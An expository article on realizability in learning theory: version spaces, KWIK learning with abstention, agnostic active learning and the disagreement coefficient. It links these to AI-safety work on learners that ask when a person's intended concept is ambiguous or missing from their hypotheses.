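# Realizability: when the concept a person meant is missing from a learner's candidate hypotheses

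## The assumption that one of the candidates is right

Realizability is the assumption, in machine learning theory, that the rule a learner is trying to find is among the rules it can consider. It matters most in supervised learning, where a person gives a program inputs labeled with the right answers, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "not cat", and the program has to work out the answers for unlabeled inputs. Any finite set of examples fits many rules. If every cat in the photographs is indoors and everything else is outdoors, the labels fit both "contains a cat" and "taken indoors", and the photographs don't show which rule the person meant.

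A hypothesis is a candidate rule that assigns an answer to every possible input and represents one thing the person might have meant. The hypothesis class is the set of all hypotheses the learner can consider. The intended concept is the rule the person had in mind, whether or not the learner can represent it. As labelled examples come in, the learner eliminates every hypothesis that gets any of them wrong, and the remaining hypotheses form the version space. A problem is realizable when the hypothesis class contains the intended concept. When it doesn't, statisticians call the class misspecified. Agnostic methods make no assumption either way and guarantee only that the learner will do about as well as the best hypothesis in the class.

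The learner can use the version space to detect ambiguity. It checks which label each surviving hypothesis gives a new input. If the labels differ, the examples so far don't settle the answer, and the learner can abstain (written ⊥) and ask the person for the label, which rules out more hypotheses. Jessica Taylor illustrated this in a talk that became *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. Her drawing shows four positive and four negative points on a plane, with four different boundaries that each separate them correctly. A new point lands on the positive side of some boundaries and the negative side of others, so the learner asks for its label.

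A system that acts on a wrong idea of what its operators want may do serious harm with a single mistake, and a system that asks whenever its instructions are ambiguous should make fewer mistakes. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a MIRI research agenda, lists building such a system as the first of its eight problems and calls it "inductive ambiguity identification". The goal is a system that makes no significant mistakes after some initial period.

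### The tank classifier

The agenda introduces the problem with a story about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network was sorting the pictures by brightness.

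Taylor and colleagues are right to call this a parable. Their source is a 1992 text by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, and *Detecting Tanks* (2015), a blog post about the story's origin, reprints the passage. It calls the story a "legend" and has no Soviet tanks. The network has to tell woods with half-hidden tanks from the same woods without them. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects the many versions, concludes that the episode probably never happened and that the story probably grew out of a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. In some versions the network picks up the angle of the shadows, and in others the way two rolls of film were developed. The essay advises people to cite real cases of biased data instead. Taylor and colleagues give one in a footnote. Tom Dietterich told them that his laboratory once prepared microscope slides of different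 kinds of bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to sort the bugs by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

The story's logic holds whatever its history. Several concepts fit the photographs equally well, and a person looking through them might notice this. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page in an online reference work with many entries on AI alignment, lists three for its own version of the story: tanks or no tanks, cloudy or sunny, and bright or dim. The person could then ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" A learner with both "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" in its version space could do much the same. The two hypotheses agree on every training photograph but disagree on a picture of an American tank in sunshine, so the learner would stop and ask when it first saw one.

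This works only if the learner has both hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues make this point about Bayesian classifiers, which spread probability over many parameter settings instead of committing to one, as an ordinary classifier does. If a Bayesian classifier has a variable for how much the light level matters, it will become unsure about exactly those pictures whose classification depends on the light. They write that the trick is to have "the right variables", and that this is quite difficult in practice.

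The Arbital page gives an example of a learner that asks questions but has the wrong variables. Illumination is a very simple concept, so the learner probably tries it first. To find the brightness boundary, it shows the user random fields of pixels at middling brightness. The confused user sees no tanks and answers "not tanks" every time, so the learner settles on a rule that a tank picture has to be quite sunny. The user's answers were all true, but they only made the brightness cut-off more precise and could not show that brightness was the wrong thing to measure.

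Taylor and colleagues write that KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the learner answers only when all its plausible hypotheses agree, makes "a strong realizability assumption". It has useful guarantees only if one of the hypotheses is correct. For the tank problem, they define a correct hypothesis as one whose probability that an image shows a tank is always well calibrated, so that about 70 per cent of the images to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent do show one. Without such a hypothesis in the class, it may be that none of the plausible hypotheses gives the right answer, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* includes the same condition in an illustration with 100 experts, one of whom has to be good.

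Taylor's talk goes further and doubts that the condition can hold outside toy problems. She argues that the actual universe won't be in the class because "your hypotheses need to fit in your head". That argument is strongest when a hypothesis has to describe the whole environment, as it does for a system that predicts everything it will observe. A rule for telling one kind of tank from another is much smaller, and a given class may well contain it. Still, nobody can check this from the labelled examples alone, since many wrong rules fit them too.

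In their agenda, Taylor and colleagues call for a learner that does not need the assumption. Ideally, they say, it would detect when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, and would flag its predictions as doubtful, perhaps by abstaining. They had no such procedure to offer and listed it as a direction for further research, alongside one existing framework that tolerates some failures of realizability but may need a very large number of labels.

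A commenter on the Arbital page on ambiguous inductions argued that missing hypotheses are not the real difficulty. In the commenter's view, a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what was going on in the tank case, since it could predict what a human would say when faced with two proposed ways of classifying a new image. The remaining problem was to get the system to care. An objection in another comment was that a designer who uses induction to teach a system what a "user" is, or what a user wants, can't assume that problem is already solved each time a basic induction comes up. The objection seems right but incomplete. The commenter's reasoner also needs the concept "what this person would say" in its class, and the argument works only if that concept is there.

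### A learner with seventeen rules

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 16, and the intended concept is "4 to 14", including both endpoints. The learner considers only the 17 threshold rules of the form "x is at least b", from b = 1, which accepts every input, to b = 17, which accepts none, so the intended concept is not among its candidates. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, use thresholds on 16 inputs, with intervals as the richer family, to study when a learner should consider more hypotheses.

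The person supplies two labels, 3→no and 4→yes. The label on 3 eliminates b = 1, 2 and 3, because they all accept 3. The label on 4 eliminates everything from b = 5 up. Only b = 4 is left, and with no other hypothesis to disagree with it, the learner never asks another question. It answers correctly on every input from 1 to 14 but wrongly answers yes on 15 and 16. Inputs like these, on which all the surviving hypotheses agree and are wrong, are unanimous errors. This learner would get a perfect score on a test that used only the numbers up to 14.

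Both labels were correct, and the learner drew the right conclusion from them given its assumptions. Riddle (1999), in course notes on concept learning, defines the inductive bias of a learning algorithm as the smallest set of assumptions that, added to the examples, makes its answers follow logically. For candidate elimination, the textbook algorithm that maintains a version space, the bias is the single assumption that the hypothesis space contains the target concept. In the example, the learner assumes that the concept is a threshold. Since 3 is outside the concept and 4 is inside, the cut-off must be 4, so 15 must be inside too. This reasoning is valid, but the concept is not a threshold.

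A label on 15 would have exposed the false premise by ruling out b = 4 and leaving the version space empty. The online textbook at artint.info treats an empty version space as proof that the target concept is not in the class, though it warns that one mislabelled example can also make the method go wrong. But this learner requests labels only where its hypotheses disagree, and they agree on 15 and 16, the only two inputs whose labels could reveal the problem.

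The learner could instead start with the 136 interval rules of the form "x is between l and u", with both ends included. The same two labels force l = 4 and leave u anywhere from 4 to 16, so 13 rules survive. On 15, the two rules that end at 15 or 16 give yes and the other eleven give no. The learner asks for the label, gets "no", and drops those two. The remaining eleven all give no on 16, so it gets 16 right without asking.

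The interval learner is safer, but it can need more questions. The threshold learner classified 5 to 14 correctly without asking about any of them, while the interval learner is unsure about all of them because any could lie beyond the end of the interval. If those inputs arrive in increasing order, it has to ask about all ten. A learner that can choose its own questions could halve the range each time and find the upper end in at most four questions.

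The largest possible class contains 65,536 rules, one for every way of answering yes or no to the 16 inputs, so no concept on these inputs can be missing from it. Two labels leave 16,384 rules. On any unlabelled input, exactly half of these give yes and half give no, whatever the person has said about the other inputs, so the learner has to ask about all fourteen that remain. The artint.info textbook says that a learner with such a "bias-free" space can conclude nothing about examples it has not seen.

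| Hypothesis class | Rules in the class | Rules left after 3→no, 4→yes | What happens on input 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 17 | 1 | Answers yes, wrongly |
| Intervals | 136 | 13 | 2 yes, 11 no: asks |
| Every yes/no rule | 65,536 | 16,384 | Half yes, half no: asks |

Moving from thresholds to intervals fixed this case because the intended concept was an interval. If the person had meant "4 to 14, except 9", the interval learner could have made the same kind of mistake. Given 3→no, 4→yes, 14→yes and 15→no, only the interval from 4 to 14 remains, so the learner wrongly answers yes on 9 without asking.

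### Three ways a concept can be missing

The threshold learner failed because its class couldn't express "4 to 14". A learner can also fail because training or search never finds a concept that its class contains, or because the person's own concept doesn't settle the new case.

Suppose a learner can represent all 136 intervals but, to save effort, tries them from widest to narrowest and stops at the first one that fits. After 3→no and 4→yes it stops at "4 to 16", and from then on it gives the same answers as the threshold learner, including the wrong ones on 15 and 16. The problem is technically realizable, so adding hypotheses would not help. The learner is limited in practice by its effective hypothesis class, meaning the hypotheses that its training or search procedure is at all likely to return. The tank network in the story is probably a case of this sort, since neural networks can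 represent far more than overall brightness, and Taylor and colleagues remark that one should expect a classifier to find very simple boundaries when those separate the training data.

A different problem arises when the person's own concept doesn't settle a case. Suppose a learner that has mastered "4 to 14" on whole numbers is given 14.5. If the person was thinking of children's ages, 14.5 belongs inside, because a child of fourteen and a half is still fourteen. If they meant lengths in centimetres, 14.5 is presumably too long. If they only ever thought about whole numbers, nothing they meant determines the answer, and a hypothesis that accepts 14.5 matches their concept as well as one that rejects it, wherever that concept applies. The learner can still ask, and the person will probably answer, but they may be making up their mind on the spot. Some alignment researchers use the term "model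 splintering" for the broader problem of a concept breaking down in a new situation because the features that defined it no longer occur together.

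## Answering only when all candidates agree

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, formalized the problem of learning to answer when the surviving hypotheses agree and ask when they don't. They had in mind reinforcement learning, where a program sees only the results of its own actions. Their opening example is a small road network with three routes from start to finish. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights the program has to learn. A program that tries only the middle route can end up with a weight of 1 for every feature. These weights match every cost it has seen, and they predict a total of 13 for the middle route and 14 for each of the others. The program then keeps taking the middle route, though the top route really costs 12. A program that checked which costs its data determine would find that one stretch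 of the top route is still uncertain, and would try it.

The KWIK protocol requires this kind of care. The learner and its environment both know the hypothesis class H. The environment picks the intended concept h* from H, then picks the inputs one at a time. On each input the learner either answers or abstains, and it receives the true label only when it abstains. A run fails if any answer is wrong. (For numerical answers, "wrong" means off by more than a set tolerance ε.) Even if the environment picks inputs adversarially, the learner must keep the probability of a failed run below a set level δ and the number of abstentions below a bound known in advance. Without that bound, the learner could meet the other requirement by never answering.

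Most guarantees in learning theory assume that training examples and later inputs come from the same source. A KWIK guarantee does not, so it still holds when the source changes. This is a large part of its appeal for a system that has to act in unfamiliar situations.

### The enumeration algorithm and its proof

For a finite class and noise-free labels, Li and colleagues use the version-space learner from the threshold example, which they call the enumeration algorithm. Its version space V starts as all of H. Each time the learner abstains on an input x, it receives the label for x and deletes from V every hypothesis that gave a different one.

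The learner abstains only when at least two surviving hypotheses differ on x. They cannot both match the label, so each abstention leads to at least one deletion. The version space starts with |H| members, and the learner stops abstaining when one is left, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

The answers are correct because the intended concept, h*, matches every true label, so the learner never deletes it. If h* was in V at the start, it is still there whenever the remaining candidates agree, and their common answer is its answer. Realizability is the assumption that h* was in V at the start, and the proof uses it only here. Balsubramani's survey *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) also identifies this as the step that uses realizability. The proof of the abstention bound does not use h*.

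Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict fights. A fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is present and another, the peacemaker, is absent, but the owner doesn't know who the two are. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the learner abstains at most 89 times, while a learner that memorised the outcome for each group might have to see all 1,024 possible groups.

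### The price of never being wrong

Any KWIK learner can become an ordinary guessing learner by guessing wherever it would have abstained, and it will then make at most as many mistakes as it would have made abstentions. Converting a guessing learner into a KWIK learner can lead to far more abstentions than the guesser made mistakes. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, use a class in which each concept accepts exactly one string of n bits, like a password. A guesser answers "no" until it is wrong once, and then it knows the string. A KWIK learner can't rule out that the next unseen string is the right one, so it may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is 1,048,575 times for 20 bits.

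Conjunctions, rules such as "the first variable is true and the fourth is false", behave similarly. A guesser can start with the strictest rule, which requires each of the n variables to be both true and false and so accepts nothing. Its rule is always at least as strict as the intended one, so it errs only by answering "no" when the answer was "yes". Its first mistake leaves at most one requirement per variable, and each later mistake removes at least one more, so it makes at most n + 1 mistakes. According to Li and colleagues, a KWIK learner may need to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 variables, the guesser makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may abstain roughly a million times.

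Some infinite classes need few abstentions. Learning a linear function of d variables takes at most d abstentions without noise, and a number that grows like d³/ε⁴ with noise. But Arbital notes that it is hard to show that anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors is KWIK-learnable, and "what this person wants" is presumably neither.

### What happens when the concept is missing

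The bar example shows this in two evenings. Suppose there are three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, and a fight breaks out only when Ann and Bob are both present, and always then. None of the six instigator–peacemaker pairs matches that rule. On the first evening, Ann and Bob come in. Two pairs predict a fight (Ann or Bob as instigator, with Cal as the absent peacemaker) and the other four predict none, so the learner abstains and then sees a fight. On the second evening, Ann comes alone. The two remaining pairs disagree, so the learner abstains again, and there is no fight. Only "Bob starts fights and Cal stops them" is left. The learner will now wrongly predict a fight when Bob comes alone and no fight when all three are present.

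The learner abstained twice, well within the limit of five. Li and colleagues require the abstention bound to hold even if h* lies outside H, though the answers need not be accurate then. They also remark that demanding no mistakes makes no sense without realizability, and Balsubramani repeats the point. Li and colleagues left adapting KWIK to that case as the last of their open problems.

The errors are also permanent. As in the threshold example, the learner gets labels only where its hypotheses disagree. Eliminated hypotheses never return to the version space, so once the remaining ones agree on an input, they always will. If their answer is wrong, the learner will repeat it each time that input appears and never ask for the label. A real bar owner would see whether a fight broke out, whatever the learner had predicted, but the KWIK learner isn't told the outcome when it makes a prediction.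 It is like a system whose operators look only at the cases it refers to them.

### Why the version space never empties

Like the artint.info textbook, Li and colleagues use an empty version space as the check for a missing concept. With yes/no labels, this check can never detect one, because a version space that starts with at least one hypothesis never becomes empty. The learner deletes hypotheses only after the remaining ones disagree, which means at least one predicts "yes" and at least one predicts "no". Whichever label the person gives, at least one hypothesis matches it and remains. This is true even if the labels are wrong, and however badly the hypothesis class fits the intended concept.

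With three possible labels, a learner can detect that the person's concept is missing from its hypotheses. Suppose it sorts messages into "keep", "archive" and "delete", and two hypotheses remain. One gives "keep" for a new message and the other gives "archive", so the learner asks. The person chooses "delete", which rules out both hypotheses. This works only when the remaining hypotheses disagree with each other as well as with the person. If both had given "keep", the learner would have kept the message without asking.

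Numerical answers offer more chances for a contradiction, depending on the class. One class that Li and colleagues study contains the functions that give the distance from each point of a plane to some unknown centre. If the learner asks about two points ten units apart and gets the answer 1 for both, no centre fits, so the learner can tell that the intended concept isn't in the class. But if the class is linear functions and the answers are noise-free, the learner never meets a contradiction, however far the intended concept is from linear. It asks only about inputs that are not weighted sums of earlier ones, and some linear function fits any labels for those inputs.

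### Larger classes and safe inputs

The obvious defence is to put more hypotheses in the class, and sometimes this adds few abstentions. Li and colleagues give an example in which inputs and answers are single numbers. A learner that considers only straight lines sees 2→2 and 8→4. The only line that fits gives 5/3 for the input 1. If the class also includes functions that measure distance from some unknown number c, the distance from 4 fits the labels too, and it gives 3 for the input 1. The two candidates disagree, so the learner abstains. The true answer is 3, so the learner with only straight lines would have made a unanimous error. Their general method for combining classes runs one learner per class and abstains when any of them abstains or when two disagree. The number of abstentions is at most the sum of the classes' separate abstention bounds, plus one for each class after the first.

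A larger class also leaves fewer inputs on which the learner can answer, as with the interval rules. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) studies this for semantic parsing, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a formal database query. Its "unanimity principle" is to give an output only when every mapping that fits the training data gives the same one. In the paper's model, each word contributes a fixed set of pieces, and the query is their sum. The method works even though the training examples don't show which word contributed which piece. "Cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa" leaves "area of Ohio", so the outputs for the first three determine the output for the fourth.

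They call an input safe when all the consistent mappings agree on it. If the true mapping is in the class, the learner is right on every safe input, by the same argument as for enumeration. No method can safely answer more, because on any other input two consistent mappings differ and either could be the true one. The class initially requires each word to contribute each piece a whole number of times, zero or more. They loosen it in two steps, first allowing fractions, which makes the computation much faster, and then negative amounts, which makes it faster still. Each step adds consistent mappings. If all the mappings in the larger set agree on an input, so do all those in the original set, so loosening the class can remove safe inputs but never add any. The learner therefore stays as precise as before but may answer less often.

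### The GeoQuery result

Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, such as "what river runs through the most states". They trained on up to 600 questions and tested on the other 280. The system gave no wrong answers at any training size. Trained on all 600, it recovered the right query pieces for 70 per cent of the test questions and the complete query for 59 per cent. The best parser of the time had 91.1 per cent precision and recall, so about one in eleven of its answers was wrong, though Khani and colleagues caution that the numbers aren't quite comparable.

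They also write that their modelling assumptions are incorrect for real data, so the proof does not cover the result. The result seems to have held largely because they repaired the class by hand. In GeoQuery "largest" means *longest* before "river" and *biggest* before "city", so a word does not always contribute the same piece. If the training data had taught the system "largest city", "city" and "river" as separate phrases, adding and subtracting them would give *biggest river* for "largest river", and every linear mapping would agree on that mistake. Khani and colleagues avoided this by using pairs of adjacent words as the basic units. "Largest river" then becomes a unit of its own, and a system that was not trained on it abstains. They could do this because they had seen the problem. They also merged two pieces of the query language, one for location and one for rivers crossing states.

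The looser class also helped. It answers least often in theory, but it fitted this data best. One piece of the query language appears in every GeoQuery query unless the question contains a proper noun. The model can express this only if it allows negative amounts, by assigning the piece to a dummy word at the end of every sentence and having each proper noun subtract it.

Two other steps make the result harder to interpret. The first, applied before training, removed every example that the linear model could not fit exactly, because it might be noise. This makes sense for mislabelled examples, but a question the model cannot express would also fail to fit, so the step may have discarded evidence of a missing concept. That evidence existed only because the training set was labelled in advance, including examples whose answers the model could already work out. An extension that asks only about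 questions it can't already work out reached the same recall with half the labels, but by the argument about linear learners, the labels it requested could never have contradicted the model. The second step was an extra filter on complete queries, which let the system answer only if exactly one arrangement of the pieces was compatible with arrangements in the training data.

The sample is also small. The system gave about 165 complete answers (59 per cent of 280), and one with a true error rate of nearly 2 per cent could get that many right about one time in twenty. The result is still good evidence that unanimity can work with an imperfect class when people know the domain well enough to patch the class. But GeoQuery has only 172 different words once the names are replaced by their types, and few tasks that worry alignment researchers are that simple.

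### Assuming the class is only slightly wrong

Szita and Szepesvári (2011) took up the open problem in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* by allowing a nonzero approximation error, a gap between the truth and the best hypothesis in the class. A guarantee then needs some limit on the gap. One such limit is a bound D, known to the learner, on how far the best hypothesis can be from the truth on any input.

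The enumeration argument extends to numerical answers when the class H is finite and its best hypothesis is always within D of the truth. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has stayed within D of all the labels, so it never deletes the best one. If the remaining hypotheses' predictions for an input span at most 2D, the learner answers with the midpoint, which is within D of the best hypothesis and so within 2D of the truth. If they span more than 2D, it abstains. No label can be within D of both the highest and lowest predictions, so each abstention leads to at least one deletion, and the learner still abstains at most |H| − 1 times. With D = 0, this is the original algorithm.

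Szita and Szepesvári found that an efficient learner of this agnostic kind still yields an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, but that learning can be "substantially slower", even in simple problems. With linear functions it can be much slower. A space of d dimensions contains exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, with every pairwise overlap at most 0.1 in size. Suppose the environment presents these directions one by one, and the truth is either 0 everywhere or 1 on a single direction and 0 on the rest. Some linear function is within 0.1 of the truth in either case, because the overlap with the exceptional direction is 1 for that direction and at most 0.1 in size for the others. A learner that has seen only zeros can't tell whether the next direction is the exception, so if it has to be accurate to within 0.2, it must abstain every time. With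 d = 10,000 there are at least 70 billion such directions, so it may have to abstain that many times, whereas a learner whose class contained the truth would abstain at most 10,000 times.

An error of at most D everywhere is also an odd assumption for a yes/no concept. A rule that misclassifies a picture is completely wrong about it, so any useful limit on the size of its errors would rule out all errors. The natural alternative is to limit the number of inputs the rule misclassifies.

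### Allowing some mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues let the learner make up to k mistakes. For k = 1, the learner compares the surviving hypotheses' predictions on each input. If fewer than √|H| are in the minority, it predicts the majority label, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention before the first mistake removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so there are at most √|H| such abstentions. A mistake leaves only the minority, fewer than √|H| hypotheses. The learner then answers only when all of them agree, which adds fewer than √|H| abstentions and keeps the total to at most 2√|H|. In general, allowing k mistakes limits abstentions to (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). With a million hypotheses, the bound is 999,999 abstentions for no mistakes, 2,000 for one and 300 for two.

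The proof still assumes realizability. Its mistake budget covers guesses on inputs where the surviving candidates disagree, but not errors on inputs where they all agree. In this model, though, the learner sees the true label after every prediction, so a unanimous error would rule out every surviving candidate, and the learner would at least know that its class was wrong. Getting these labels takes no extra work when the outcome is revealed anyway, as in the bar, but if a person has to supply each one, the learner loses the saving in labels that made it worth answering only some of the time.

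Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, dropped realizability in the same setting. They assume that the truth differs from some hypothesis in the class on at most l inputs. They show that if the learner must make fewer than l mistakes, an adversary can in some cases force it to abstain any number of times, even when the class contains a single hypothesis. In the simplest case, l = 1 and no mistakes are allowed. The one hypothesis always gives "yes", but the truth may have one exception, and any new input could be it, so the learner has to abstain. Letting the learner randomise its answers doesn't help.

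If the learner is allowed k mistakes, and k is at least the number of exceptions l, its mistakes and abstentions together total at most about 2.7(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l)). With a million hypotheses and five exceptions, allowing five mistakes gives a useless bound of about 16 million, while allowing ten gives about 300. The learner can therefore tolerate a few exceptions if it is allowed a few more mistakes than there are exceptions. But a missing concept usually produces more than a few exceptions. For example, a learner that can use only brightness will get every sunny picture of an American tank wrong, and there is no limit to how many such pictures someone could take.

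## Active learning when no hypothesis is correct

A KWIK guarantee must hold for any inputs the environment picks, and it allows no wrong answers. Active learning relaxes both requirements. The inputs come at random from one fixed source, and the learner only has to finish with a rule that is wrong on a small share of them. Unlabelled inputs are freely available but labelling takes a person's time, and the learner chooses which inputs the person labels. Because a few errors are acceptable, the learner can have a useful guarantee even if its hypothesis class lacks the intended concept.

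Choosing which inputs to label can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. To find a cut-off on a line that puts at most a share ε of inputs on the wrong side, a learner needs about 1/ε labels if it picks inputs at random, but only about log₂(1/ε) if it uses binary search. For ε = 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 labels against 10. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, start from this example and point out that a few misleading labels can send the search to the wrong place.

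### One mistake can remove the best rule

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) extended the idea behind binary search to other hypothesis classes. Their algorithm, CAL, deletes contradicted hypotheses as the enumeration algorithm does, but it chooses which inputs to have labeled. It picks each one at random from the region of disagreement, the set of inputs on which at least two surviving hypotheses differ, and works out the new, smaller region after each label.

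Suppose CAL starts with the 17 threshold rules on the numbers 1 to 16, the person means "4 to 14", and all sixteen inputs are equally common. No threshold rule is correct, but the best one, "x is at least 4", is wrong only on 15 and 16. If CAL queries 15 first, the person correctly answers "no", and CAL deletes every rule that accepts 15, including the best one. The two remaining rules are "x is at least 16" and the rule that accepts nothing. They differ only on 16, so CAL queries it, and the person again answers "no". This leaves the rule that accepts nothing, which is wrong on 11 of the 16 inputs.

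The outcome depends on which input from 4 to 16 CAL happens to ask about first, since labels on 1, 2 and 3 don't rule out the best threshold. In 11 of the 13 cases the answer is "yes", which removes 15 and 16 from the region of disagreement, and CAL then finds the best threshold. In the other two the answer is "no", and CAL ends with the rule that accepts nothing.

Balcan and colleagues use "noise" for anything that stops the best hypothesis from fitting every label, including a mismatch between the class and the target, so the labels here count as noisy even though the person made no errors. Deleting a hypothesis after one contradiction is safe only under realizability. Without it, every hypothesis is wrong on some input, and a contradiction means only that the learner has found such an input.

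### Keeping every rule that might still be best

Balcan and colleagues repaired CAL by requiring stronger evidence before it deletes a hypothesis. Their algorithm, A² (for "agnostic active"), requests labels for a batch of random inputs from the region of disagreement and uses standard statistics to calculate a lower and an upper bound on each surviving hypothesis's error rate there. With high probability, these bounds hold for all the hypotheses at once. A² deletes a hypothesis only when its lower bound is above another hypothesis's upper bound, which means the other is almost certainly better. Once the deletions have at least halved the region, A² starts a new round with fresh labels from what is left.

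In the sixteen-number example, suppose every threshold's error rate on the first batch equals its true error rate, with bounds 0.1 to either side. The best threshold, "x is at least 4", has an error rate of 2/16, or 0.125, so its upper bound is 0.225. A² deletes every rule whose lower bound is above that, meaning every rule with an error rate above 0.325. The rules with cut-offs from 1 to 7 survive, and they disagree only on the inputs 1 to 6. A² draws the next batches from those inputs. The best threshold makes no mistakes on them and each of the others makes at least one, so with enough labels only the best is left. Bounds this tight take about 330 labels under a standard inequality. That is far too many for sixteen inputs but reasonable for a source with millions, since the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

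The proof that A² works has two steps. If the bounds hold, the best hypothesis always survives, because its lower bound is at most its true error rate, which is at most every other hypothesis's true error rate and so at most every upper bound. The second step shows why A² can ignore inputs outside the region. Let Δ be the share of inputs inside it. The error rate of a surviving hypothesis h is then

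error(h) = Δ · e(h) + (1 − Δ) · f,

where e(h) is its error rate inside the region and f is its error rate outside. All the survivors give the same answers outside, so f is the same for each of them, and the one that does best inside does best overall.

Sampling only from the region where the surviving hypotheses disagree also makes them easier to tell apart. *Rates of convergence in active learning*, a 2011 analysis, notes that the difference between two hypotheses' error rates can be larger inside the region by a factor of 1/Δ, where Δ is the fraction of inputs in the region. If two rules differ by 1 percentage point overall and the region holds a tenth of the inputs, they can differ by 10 points inside it. The number of labels needed to detect a difference falls with the square of its size, so detecting this one may take a hundredth as many labels.

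The term f contains the unanimous errors. After the first round in the example, all seven survivors wrongly accept 15 and 16, so f is 2 in 10 for the inputs from 7 to 16. A² never has to measure f. Balcan and colleagues call it "almost contradictory" that A² can sometimes choose a nearly best hypothesis with fewer labels than it would take to estimate that hypothesis's error rate. This is a drawback for someone worried about a missing concept, because the learner can finish with nearly the best rule in its class without any estimate of whether that rule is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs or 30.

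### When the learner's questions skew its evidence

If the class contains the intended concept, it doesn't matter how the learner chooses its questions, because any label that contradicts a hypothesis rules it out. If the concept is missing, the learner has to compare error rates instead, and a hypothesis's error rate on the questions can be very different from its error rate on ordinary inputs. Balcan and colleagues call this the main challenge of the agnostic case. They also describe most active learning strategies as "noise seeking", since searching for a boundary tends to lead to inputs whose labels conflict.

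For the threshold learner, those inputs are 14, 15 and 16, where the labels change from yes to no, which no threshold can match. Suppose it has collected 52 labels, 13 on each of these three inputs and one on each of the other thirteen. "x is at least 4" gets 26 of the labels wrong and the rule that accepts nothing gets 23 wrong, so a learner that just counted mistakes would choose the second. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make it more confident in that choice.

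Importance weighting corrects the count by multiplying each label's weight by how often the input occurs naturally, divided by how often the learner asks about it. Each input here occurs naturally 1/16 of the time. The learner asks about 14, 15 and 16 a quarter of the time each, so those labels get a weight of 1/4. It asks about each of the others 1/52 of the time, so their labels get a weight of 3.25. The best threshold's 26 mistakes now come to 6.5. The other rule's 23 come to 35.75, because ten of them are on inputs the learner rarely asked about. Divided by 52, these totals are 2/16 and 11/16, which are the true error rates. With random sampling, the estimates vary but equal the true error rates on average, because the frequency with which the learner asks about an input cancels out.

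The weighting correction works only if the learner has some chance of asking about every input, since no weight can make up for a label it never sees. The correction can also be unstable. If the learner asks about an input only 1% as often as it occurs, each answer gets a weight of 100, so one unusual answer can swing the estimate. A² avoids weights by discarding its old labels at the start of each round and drawing a new random batch, which is a fair sample of the current region.

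Weighting makes the comparison between hypotheses in the class fair, but it can't add a hypothesis to the class. The weighted threshold learner still picks "x is at least 4" and gets 15 and 16 wrong. However, it still occasionally queries inputs on which its hypotheses agree, whereas a learner that makes only the most informative queries may never query an input that would show they are all wrong.

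### How quickly the region of disagreement shrinks

The number of labels that CAL or A² needs depends on how much of the input space remains in dispute among hypotheses that are all close to the best one. The disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007 according to *Activized Learning* (2011), measures this. Take the best hypothesis h* and collect every hypothesis that differs from it on at most a share r of inputs. Let Δ(r) be the share of inputs on which any two hypotheses in this collection disagree. The coefficient is the largest value the ratio can take:

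θ = sup Δ(r)/r, over all r > 0.

For threshold rules, θ is at most 2. The cut-off of a hypothesis within r of h* can move past at most a share r of the inputs in either direction, so these hypotheses disagree on at most a share 2r of the inputs. For example, if h* is "x is at least 4" and r = 1/16, the other hypotheses within r have cut-offs 3 and 5. The three hypotheses disagree only on inputs 3 and 4, which are 2/16 of the inputs.

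The coefficient can be far larger. Suppose the class contains the rule "always no" and, for each input, a rule that accepts only that input. Each of these rules differs from "always no" on one input in 16, but together they differ from it on all 16, so θ is 16. With a million inputs, θ would be a million. If the intended concept could be any of the single-input rules, the learner can do little better than check the inputs one by one. *Activized Learning* notes that for many problems, active learning needs no fewer labels in the worst case than learning from randomly drawn inputs.

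Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026) show in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* that both extremes occur in decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of questions about its features. If the inputs form a regular grid and no path through a tree tests the same feature twice, θ grows only like a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. If either condition fails, trees can pick out very small groups of inputs, and θ can be as large as in the single-input example. For linear boundaries, Sharma (2026) shows in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* that θ can grow like log(1/ε) or like 1/ε, depending on how heavy the tails of the input distribution are.

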